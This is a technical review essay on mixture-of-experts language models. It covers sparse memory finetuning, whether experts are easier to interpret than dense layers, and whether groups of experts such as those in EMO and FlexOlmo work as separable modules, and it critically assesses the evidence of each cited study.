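The optimiser accounts for part of the difference between the methods. The main comparison uses SGD for sparse memory finetuning and AdamW for the other two, because each method worked best that way. AdamW can move slots even when their gradient is zero. Lin and colleagues report that sparse memory finetuning still caused less forgetting than the other two when all three used AdamW, and that switching it to SGD reduced forgetting further.

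With SGD, the other methods also forgot less, but they learned less. At very low learning rates they barely changed the model, which scored 0.14 on NaturalQuestions and 0.36 on the new facts. In LoRA's best run on the new facts, its score on them rose to 0.58 and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.09, a loss of about a third instead of 71%. Sparse memory finetuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts. Its advantage is real in this experiment, but the figures of 89%, 71% and 11% overstate how much of it comes from confining the updates.

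Lin and colleagues also found that a question and all the paraphrases of its fact typically shared 100 to 500 slots, but updating 25 was often enough for the model to answer correctly. A small update can therefore add a fact, but this doesn't show that deleting a few slots would remove a fact the model learned in ordinary training.

The experiments cover only factual learning in a fairly small model. Developers can already give a model new facts without changing its weights, by letting it search a collection of documents. Lin and colleagues hope that sparse updates will also help models learn skills such as coding, where looking up an answer is harder, but they have not tested this.

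### Adding memory layers to an existing model

Most published models have no memory layers, so a group at the University of Michigan tried adding them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The group's first paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), replaced three feedforward layers with memory layers. After some general training to repair the damage, the model learned new facts with less forgetting than under full finetuning. This is weak evidence, because the paper shows the results only as curves and gives conflicting descriptions of the training data.

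The same four researchers ran a clearer comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions, with memory layers that either replaced three feedforward layers or worked alongside them. For the results below, they replaced TF-IDF with a rule that favours slots with a larger share of reads in the new batch than in general text.

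| Method | Medical questions, % correct | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory replacing feedforward layers | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory alongside feedforward layers | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Replacing the feedforward layers with memory worked badly, but adding memory alongside them allowed some learning with almost no forgetting. The gain was 2.5 points, about half of LoRA's, and it fell to 0.2 points when the same design used TF-IDF as its ranking rule. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model had trained with its memory layer from the start, and sparse updates taught it as much as the other methods did.

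The comparison doesn't show that sparse updates are better than training less, because Gupta and colleagues report only one LoRA setting. A gentler setting might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues varied the settings of each method, and sparse memory finetuning still gave the best combinations of learning and retention.

Each step in Gupta and colleagues' experiment updates only 512 of the 16,384 slots in a memory layer, but the selection changes from batch to batch. Over the whole run, training can change any of the 44 million weights in the slots, so a long series of small updates could still overwrite earlier learning. The new layers also had to be trained on general conversations before being trained on medical questions. Gupta and colleagues say they did not separate the effect of this general training from that of confining the updates. The general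 training may be why perplexity was slightly better than in the original model.

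## Inspectability: whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers

The argument that sparse routing makes a network easier to interpret has four steps:

1. A layer that runs only a few experts per token can afford many more neurons, so it has less reason to store several features in the same ones.
2. With less superposition, single neurons respond to single concepts.
3. The router sends each expert a limited range of tokens, so the neurons in one expert do related work.
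4. A person or a language model can therefore describe a whole expert in one sentence.

Herbst and colleagues defend every step of this argument, but each step needs its own evidence. If they are right, a researcher could understand a layer by labelling 64 or 128 experts instead of many thousands of neurons.

### Superposition in toy mixtures

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the first step by adding a router and experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy task of compressing and recovering artificial features. Each chosen expert compresses the input to h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction in which the expert stores one feature. The column has a length of about 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if it ignores it, so adding up the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features:

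features per dimension = (|w₁|² + |w₂|² + …) / number of dimensions

Chess, French and cookery, packed 120 degrees apart in two neurons, give 3/2 = 1.5. Anything above 1 means superposition.

The main comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model kept all 20 dimensions together, and the mixtures split them into 4 experts of 5 dimensions each, 10 of 2 or 20 of 1. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose, because features stored in different experts can't interfere with each other inside either expert.

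This result is weaker than it looks. The share of experts that were active stayed between 20% and 25%, so the experiment shows the effect of splitting a layer into more experts, not of running a smaller share of them. The measure for mixtures also averages superposition over experts and then divides by the number of active experts, k. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weights in that average in two different ways. If the weights are gate weights that add up to 1, the measured superposition of the 20-expert model, where k = 5, is a fifth of its experts' actual average. The 4-expert model is unaffected because its k is 1.

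The dense model also reconstructed the input more accurately at every feature frequency, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Superposition is useful in this task, and the mixtures had less of it partly because they stored fewer features.

Dense toy models also show phase changes. As a feature becomes rarer or less important, the model switches abruptly between giving it its own dimension, packing it in with others and ignoring it. Chaudhari and colleagues mapped these switches for tasks with two or three features, training ten models at each setting and keeping the best. The boundaries were clear in the dense models, but most became gradual with two or three experts, and at moderate feature frequencies neighbouring settings produced all three outcomes. It is therefore harder to predict from a feature's frequency how a mixture will store it. Each expert had as many dimensions as the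 whole dense model, so it is unsurprising that the mixtures needed less superposition.

Extra experts did not guarantee clean features either. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 larger toy mixtures of 10 experts each from ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature free of superposition. Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, so the second step requires looking at the neurons of real models.

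### Looking for a concept in one neuron

Herbst and colleagues did this with k-sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept, such as "this token is part of a code comment", from a layer's neurons. A k-sparse probe uses only k of them (here k counts neurons, not active experts). The method has four steps:

1. Record the neurons' outputs on tokens with the concept and tokens without it.
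2. For each neuron, find the difference between its average outputs on the two groups.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences in either direction.
4. Train a linear classifier on those k neurons with 75% of the tokens, and test it on the rest.

The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall R (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags):

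F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the layer probably has a neuron for that concept. If the score keeps rising with k, the layer spreads the concept over many neurons.

Herbst and colleagues probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of LaTeX, 20 properties of code and 10 surface features of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they reported the best result from any layer of a dense model and from any expert in any layer of a mixture. The mixtures scored higher in nearly every comparison. The gap was widest when probes used a single neuron, and the mixtures' single-neuron probes were often nearly perfect.

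They matched most of the models by active parameters, which leaves the mixtures with many more weights in total. To check whether total size explains the result, they compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which stores about 7 billion weights and uses about 1 billion per token, with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. The mixture still scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25% of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. They conclude that sparser routing makes neurons cleaner.

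However, these two models also differ in many other ways. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's developers built its experts from an already trained dense model, which would explain why the experts specialise so little.

A high probe score with one neuron shows that the neuron responds to a concept, but doesn't prove that it is monosemantic, because it may respond to other concepts too. For example, a neuron that responds to both code comments and recipes would score perfectly on comments if the comparison tokens included no recipes.

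### How the search could favour experts

Reporting the best result from anywhere in a model gives an advantage to models with more places to look. These are the numbers for four of the models, calculated from the layer sizes that Herbst and colleagues list:

| Model | Activation ratio | Layers or experts searched | Neurons searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 352,256 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3,670,016 |
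| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |

Having more neurons is a real advantage of sparse routing, so the comparison shouldn't remove it entirely. Neuron count also doesn't fully explain the trend among mixtures, because Mixtral has more than three quarters as many neurons as Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the number of separate experts rises steadily as routing gets sparser, and each additional expert is another chance to get a high score by luck.

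Luck could raise the best expert's score considerably. Herbst and colleagues test each probe on tokens it was not trained on, but they don't describe checking the best-scoring probe on a further set of tokens. They start with 5,000 tokens per concept, and an even share for one Qwen3-30B-A3B expert is about 312, of which 78 are test tokens. If every expert had a probe that was right 90% of the time, each would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of getting all 78 right, so one or two of the 6,144 experts would probably score 100%. Qwen3-4B, a dense model in the study, has 36 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens. If its probes were also right 90% of the time, the best would score about 92%. Real experts are not all equally good, so this calculation only shows how large the effect of luck could be.

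Probing an expert only on tokens that the router sent to it could also favour experts. Herbst and colleagues balance the tokens with and without the concept before applying this filter, but don't describe rebalancing them afterwards. If nine in ten of an expert's remaining tokens were comments, a probe that always predicted "comment" would have an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Searching for the best expert would tend to find such cases.

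The filter can also make the task harder, because the router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, and similar tokens are harder to tell apart. But an expert's neuron has to detect only the comments that reach that expert, while a neuron in a dense layer has to detect all comments.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they present the scores as an upper bound for both designs. The OLMo comparison controls for total size, but not for the filter or the number of candidates.

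Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the effect of lucky selection. To test whether the routers' filtering of tokens explains the result, researchers could divide the tokens into the groups that OLMoE's routers form and probe OLMo-7B's neurons within each group, with the same number of groups and the same balance. If the dense neurons then scored just as well, the result would come from sorting the tokens rather than from the experts themselves. An easier check is to score each expert's neuron on all tokens, counting its output as zero wherever the expert didn't run.

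A study that did not pick the best case found the opposite result for a different part of the layer. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained small models on science and code and sampled 100 coordinates per layer from the vector that the feedforward layer adds to the residual stream. A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages in which it was strongly active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the score corrects for this:

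specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

Here r is the rating of a coordinate's own description and q is the rating of a description borrowed from another coordinate. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard mixture 0.268. This is compatible with the results of Herbst and colleagues, who probed the neurons inside experts. An expert's neurons could each be easy to interpret even if their effects become mixed when the layer adds up the experts' outputs. But a researcher who wants to follow a computation from one layer to the next has to understand the combined output too.

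### Labelling whole experts

The third and fourth steps concern experts as units. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of another mixture, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ran 2 million tokens through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert they kept the 40 snippets with the highest peak in

gate weight × length of the expert's output vector

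A language model read 20 of these snippets, along with the words that the expert promoted most at each peak, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another copy of the model then used the label to judge 20 new snippets, ten from this expert's peaks and ten from the peaks of other experts in the layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B many exceeded 0.9.

Some labels failed because the examples suggested the wrong rule. One expert in an early layer responds to text that follows word beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we". Its example snippets happened to include "upholstered", "WeWork" and "Wehrmacht", so the label described word endings in brands, names and technical terms, and scored 0.38.

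The scores are also less impressive than they appear. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out that with ten snippets of each kind, always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67. They gave the same labelling method a stricter test, with 15 snippets in which the router had chosen the expert and 85 in which it had not, so that always answering "active" gives 0.26. The labels scored 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On OLMoE, listing the 100 tokens that each expert received most often scored higher, at 0.342. About 19% of OLMoE's labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

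Lasy and colleagues used different language models and a stricter judge, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the drop probably comes mainly from the choice of snippets. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 out of 2 million tokens, and Herbst and colleagues based each label on the expert's 20 strongest snippets. Such a label can describe what the expert does when it is most active and miss most of what it does the rest of the time.

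Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. They wrote 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each prompt had a word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should then promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" should activate an expert that promotes "room". They ranked the layer's 64 experts by direct contribution to the target word, which is how much each expert's output raises that word's score, excluding effects through later layers. In most cases the labelled expert was among the top eight.

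OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, and the rest contribute nothing. An expert therefore ranks in the top eight by contribution whenever the router chooses it and its contribution is positive. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not choose the expert 80% of the time, but an expert with an even share of traffic would be absent from 87.5% of tokens anyway. The test shows that the labels predict routing much better than chance. It doesn't show that the model would predict a different word without the expert, because it included no ablation (switching the expert off to see what changes).

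### What experts specialise in

Published analyses differ on how experts divide the work. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reports find that experts specialise by topic, with text from different domains activating clearly different sets of experts. The Mixtral paper looked for specialisation by topic and found no obvious pattern. The paper on OpenMoE, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found that routing depends on the token itself and hardly on its context.

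Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think that OpenMoE's result comes from too little training. In gpt-oss-20b, they found that the first layer sent "apple" to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers the experts increasingly differed between the two. So routing can be based on the token in early layers and on context in later ones.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in topics or tokens. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes abbreviations from role-playing games. They also sorted the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some increase is almost inevitable, because splitting a cluster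 can raise the measured difference but can't lower it. The size of the increase is therefore better evidence for narrow tasks than the fact that the difference increased.

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert has many narrow roles with little in common. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when it would be selected. They also grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions. If an expert had a single theme, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to special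 commands in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

They suggest that this arrangement reduces interference. Code and cooking rarely appear in the same text, so they can share an expert just as rare features share a neuron. Load balancing may also lead experts to handle unrelated topics, since it spreads each topic's tokens over many experts, especially when batches are small.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing using the geometry of the model's internal vectors. Similar vectors must get similar router scores, but very different vectors can get similar scores too, and measurements in five models confirmed both points. An expert's specialty therefore depends on how the network arranges its vectors, and researchers don't fully understand that arrangement even in dense models.

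The same team found patterns that would make routing hard to use for inspection. They ran solutions to 30 competition problems from 60 reasoning models through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to two different problems by the same model.

In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading. The model used different experts only once it began to write an answer, so monitoring routing only during the prompt would have missed the difference.

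Zhou and colleagues partly reconcile these findings. They found that 66% to 83% of the neurons important for only one domain were in experts with an unusually high concentration of them. These experts made up 13% to 23% of a layer, depending on the model. They receive more tokens from that domain but still process text from others, so routing can vary by topic even if no expert is dedicated to one. Some apparent domain neurons may instead respond to the format of a test. Multiple-choice questions and written answers in the same subject shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, whereas two samples of the same format shared 61% to 67%.

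Most of these findings are compatible. An expert can do one narrow job when it is most active and many unrelated jobs the rest of the time, while still receiving a disproportionate amount of medical text. But the evidence contradicts the idea that each topic has its own expert. A group of experts may correspond to a topic better than any single expert does, as in EMO, where all the tokens in a document use experts from a shared pool.

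Training can also make labels out of date. When Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance, the rankings at the start and end of pretraining correlated at only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. Expert rankings changed less from one checkpoint to the next, so an expert's ranking can stay stable while the rankings of its neurons change. Neuron rankings changed again in the first round of finetuning, but hardly at all after that. Researchers who want lasting labels should therefore label neurons after that round.

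### Layers built to be interpretable

Some designs aim for interpretability from the start instead of hoping that it comes with sparse routing. (A related approach sets most individual weights to zero so that people can trace small circuits.)

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang et al., 2025) introduces MoE-X, which treats a mixture as one very wide layer in which most neurons output zero. Its experts use ReLU, and its router preferentially sends each token to the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. Yang and colleagues tested it on ordinary text and on chess, where a program can check whether a neuron tracks a property of the board. They report performance comparable to dense models and better perplexity than GPT-2, with neurons that are easier to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison is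 weak evidence of how much performance a modern model would lose with this design.

Monet, from Park and colleagues (2025), uses so many experts that each can be narrow. Each layer has 262,144 experts, formed by pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves, as product keys combine half-keys, so the number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Park and colleagues report results competitive with dense models of similar size.

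They also tested whether knowledge can be edited by switching off the experts most associated with a school subject, a programming language or toxic text. They report that the model lost mainly the targeted ability and kept its general performance. This is better evidence than a label because it involves changing the model and measuring the result. But each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts, so deleting one expert's weights would damage more than a thousand others. The edits instead block combinations of halves and leave the weights in the model.

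In the multilinear mixtures of Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), each expert's weight matrix is a different combination of the same small set of parts, so the layer never has to store or multiply the full matrices. The layer can combine many experts at once instead of selecting a few, which avoids the training problems of top-k routing. The evidence comes mostly from image models. As the number of experts increased, individual experts affected fewer classes of image. The researchers also corrected a bias in a face classifier by hand. They trained a GPT-2-sized language model with comparable accuracy, but gave only examples of specialised experts in it.

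*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield et al., 2025) presents Mixture of Decoders, which replaces a feedforward layer in a trained dense model with tens of thousands of sublayers. These learn to reproduce the original layer's output, with only a few active on each token. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, Mixture of Decoders reproduced the original layer more accurately than transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, at the same level of sparsity. Its features did about as well as theirs in probing and steering tests, so its advantage is a closer match to the original model rather than clearer features.

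Mankash and colleagues designed the Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer to keep experts' outputs from mixing. Each expert reads the token's whole vector but writes to a single coordinate that no other expert in that layer can change. Their models have 768 experts, one per coordinate, and run 38 on each token. In a controlled task with 32 hidden causes, the routers of a standard mixture and a MoWE model learned about equally well which cause was present. The standard mixture then blended this information when it added up the experts' outputs, while MoWE kept it in fewer coordinates.

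MoWE's coordinates scored 0.523 on specificity, well above the dense model's 0.375. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs reached 0.489, so a researcher can get most of the improvement without changing the model. The autoencoder's features only approximate what the model computes, whereas MoWE's coordinates are part of the model, although later layers can still mix them.

MoWE's outputs were clearer, but its predictions were worse than the standard mixture's. The dense model had a loss of 2.452, MoWE 2.417 and the standard mixture 2.22, so MoWE achieved only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement over the dense model. However, the standard mixture used 3.3% more compute per token than MoWE and stored a third more weights.

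## Modularity: whether a group of experts works alone

An expert can have a clear role and still be useless without the others. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets, for example, depends on other experts to write the formula inside them. Specialisation describes what an expert does when the router chooses it. Modularity is a stronger property: a group of experts is modular if it can do a whole job, such as answering law questions, after someone deletes the rest. This can be tested directly:

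1. Choose a domain, such as law or school mathematics.
2. Run a few examples from it through the model and rank each layer's experts by their average routing probability.
3. Keep the highest-ranked experts in each layer and delete the others.
4. Measure how much of the full model's score in that domain survives.

Wang and colleagues ran this subset test on a standard mixture of experts and on EMO, a model they designed to pass it. They used exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, grouped into domains such as physics, health and law. The standard model's scores fell by about 10 points when it kept 25% of its experts and by about 15 when it kept 12.5%. With all its experts, it scored 42.4 on MMLU, so a 15-point drop there would leave it barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

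Finetuning the reduced model didn't close the gap. Easy-EP, a way of choosing experts that takes more computation, helped when the subset was large, but the scores still fell sharply as the subset shrank.

The standard model's routing suggests why. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them and got groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Law and physics questions both contain all of these, so both need experts from many groups.

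### How EMO trains experts to work in groups

EMO needs no subject labels. It relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually share a subject, and makes them share a pool of experts too. For each document, an EMO layer works as follows during training:

1. The router calculates softmax values for every token, and the layer averages them over the document.
2. The training program draws a pool size d at random, between the number of experts a token uses and the number of routed experts in the layer.
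3. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. For each token, the layer sets the values of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. It then picks the token's top experts from the pool as usual.

A shared expert also runs on every token. Here is the calculation for a three-token document, with four routed experts, a pool of two and one routed expert per token:

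| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Token B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Token C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The pool is experts 1 and 3. Token C would normally go to expert 4, but now goes to expert 3 with a gate weight of 0.30/(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.75. Expert 3, not expert 4, therefore learns from token C. Over many documents on similar subjects, the same experts should keep learning together.

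The pool depends on the whole document, including tokens the model has yet to predict, so it could leak some information about them. The leak should be much smaller than when each expert picks its own tokens, because the whole document shares one pool.

The random pool size matters because people will want subsets of different sizes. Wang and colleagues compared it with a fixed pool of 32 in models trained on 130 billion tokens. These are the MMLU scores with different numbers of experts kept:

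| Pool size in training | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

With a fixed pool size, the model did worse using all its experts than using 32 of them. Random pool sizes removed that problem and also improved performance with the smallest subsets.

EMO also needs the balancing loss computed over the whole batch, because computing it over only a few documents would push each document's tokens toward different experts again.

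### What survives in a subset

The main EMO model and the standard model it was compared with have the same architecture, with 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters. Both trained on a trillion tokens, followed by 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. With all their experts, they scored as follows:

| Test | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
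| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe EMO and the standard model as matching. That is roughly right, but EMO is behind in four of the five rows, and its GSM8K score is about a seventh lower. Modularity seems to reduce performance slightly.

In return, EMO keeps most of its ability when it loses most of its experts:

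| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

Scores on the exam questions drop by about 1 point with a quarter of the experts and by up to 3 points with an eighth. A 32-expert subset has roughly 3.6 billion weights, so at two bytes each it needs about 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 for the full model. In the shorter training run, subsets of 32 and 8 experts matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, including a dense one.

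A single prompt containing a few worked examples was enough data to choose the experts. Simply ranking them by routing probability did about as well as Easy-EP, while randomly chosen subsets soon did no better than guessing.

These averages leave out the "other" category of both exams, which collects questions that fit nowhere else. In that category, EMO's subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that abilities are concentrated in particular groups of experts, since no small group can cover a category with no common subject. That reading is sensible, but it implies that the method is limited to jobs with a clear subject.

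*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* provides some outside evidence. It pruned EMO and the standard model to seven routed experts plus the shared one, which made them dense because every token then used all the remaining experts. The pruned EMO's perplexity was about 87 times lower than the pruned standard model's. After both were trained further to imitate the full models, the pruned EMO still scored 3.61 points higher on benchmarks.

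A developer may be able to get some of this modularity without training from scratch. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its trillion tokens and applied the document pools only during the final 50 billion, less than 5% of the training. The resulting model lost 3.5 points on MMLU with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16, which is clearly worse than EMO but much better than the standard model.

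### What EMO's groups specialise in

Wang and colleagues grouped the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities and had a language model name the groups. EMO's groups included health and wellness, US politics and elections, and reviews of films, music and books. Tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same group, except for first tokens, which formed their own group, presumably because the model has no context at that point.

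EMO's training rewards consistent routing within a document, so consistency there is unsurprising. The more informative result is that different documents on the same subject use similar experts. Across 24 subject labels assigned to web pages, the standard model's expert use was similar for most pairs of subjects (cosine similarity above 0.6). In EMO, the similarity was below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related subjects used more similar experts than unrelated ones.

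Groups like these could let developers update one subject at a time. As a first test, Wang and colleagues finetuned a 32-expert subset by itself and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but still performed worse than the finetuned subset alone.

### Training the experts separately

Another approach starts from labelled data and gives each domain its own expert. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a dense model, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. The copies improved in their own fields but forgot other things. The code model's score on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 58.5 to 29.9. The researchers then merged the three copies with the original model:

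1. The four models' feedforward layers became the four experts in each layer.
2. Attention and all other weights became the average of the four models' weights.
3. A new router learned to choose two experts per token while the whole model trained on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

The merged model averaged 47.9 across five groups of tests. A dense model trained on the same data averaged 44.5, though it used fewer weights per token. A mixture that started from four identical copies and used slightly more compute averaged 47.3. Separate training therefore added little to the score. Its main advantage is that the copies can train without constant communication between processors.

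The experts also didn't keep the roles their training data suggested. Without a balancing loss, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With the loss, the code expert became dominant for both code and mathematics. Because the last stage trains all the experts on all the data, deleting the code expert would leave some of what the model learned from code in the other weights.

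Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, do without joint training, so that organisations can contribute an expert without sharing their data. Everyone starts from the same dense model of 7 billion weights, trained on public text. Each data owner then takes these steps:

1. Make a model with two experts, both copies of the public model's feedforward layers.
2. Freeze one expert and everything else that came from the public model, including attention.
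3. Train the other expert, and its router row, on the private data.

Each new expert learns to work beside the same frozen expert, which makes experts from different owners fairly compatible even though they never trained together. When Shi and colleagues left this step out, the merged model's average score was 38.8 instead of 46.7.

The router needs some care too. A router row starts as the average embedding (a vector that represents a text's content) of sample documents from the owner's data. Merging simply stacks the rows into one router. But each row has competed only with the public expert's row, and never with those of other owners. Shi and colleagues therefore give each new expert a negative bias bᵢ, so that it beats the public expert only if

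rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x

The developer can also tune the merged router on public documents that resemble the private ones, which raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

These scores come from a version with experts for mathematics, code and educational text alongside the public one. The public model alone scored 36.9. An ordinary mixture trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data, and 51.5 with the same data and twice the compute. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the score by nearly 4 points when both models saw all of it. The gap was largest on programming tests, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the joint model 27.0.

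Running the model also takes a lot of compute. The complete FlexOlmo uses four of its eight experts for each token, or 20 billion of its 37 billion weights. That is nearly three times as many weights as the public model uses, so FlexOlmo, which is built for modularity, saves little of the compute that a mixture of experts usually saves.

### What opting out removes

A data owner withdraws from FlexOlmo by removing the expert trained on their data, along with its router row. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. The training procedure is stronger evidence that removing the expert deletes what the model learned from the news data, because no other expert trained on that data.

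That guarantee covers only the data, and the model can keep the ability. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing before any expert was added, and the complete FlexOlmo scored 80.7, so most of this ability evidently came from public text. Removing the mathematics expert would probably lower scores far more, because the public model scored 8.2 on two mathematics tests and the complete model scored 48.5.

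Some of an expert's training text may be recoverable while the expert is in the model. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, and it reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of them. A public model that had never trained on that data did so for 0.1%.

### Whether the busiest experts cause the behaviour

The subset test picks experts by how much the router uses them. This works in EMO, but in ordinary models a heavily used expert may do something other experts could do equally well. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) found that routing statistics poorly predict which experts matter when removed.

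Redundancy probably explains part of this. Engmann and colleagues also switched off seven of the eight experts that OLMoE had chosen for a token, in one layer at a time. Perplexity rose by less than 9% on average in the early and middle layers they tested, but by about 54% in the last layer. Almost any rule for choosing which experts to delete will therefore look good in the earlier layers. The standard model in the subset test, however, lost experts in every layer at once, so the small errors could add up.

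A single expert can still affect the output. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in one case, switching off one expert cut the probability that "brain" would follow "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The researchers identified the expert by its routing weight on this prompt, a more specific measure than its average use over a large collection of text. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain" experts, which are active on a subject, from "driver" experts, which change the output when their routing scores change.

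In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) report the most detailed test on a large model. They studied Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. For each of six kinds of text, they chose a family of 16 experts that the router favoured most compared with other text. They fixed these families before removing any experts, then switched off one family at a time and measured how much the loss rose on each kind of text.

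A family of experts counted as a module if removing it hurt performance on its own kind of text clearly more than removing 16 random experts did. The harm to performance on any other kind also had to be at most a third of the harm on its own kind.

| Family removed | Rise in loss on its own text | Threshold from random removals | Largest rise on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
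| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable |

Only the Arabic family passed when Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty. Removing it raised the perplexity of Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. The Spanish and mathematics families passed only on the raw figures, Spanish narrowly.

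The result also depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics family lowered the model's accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems, but also by 11 points on general exam questions. Without the code family, the model was much worse at predicting code but solved as many programming problems as before. The accuracy tests used only 25 to 80 questions each, so they are weak evidence that the model can do without the code experts.

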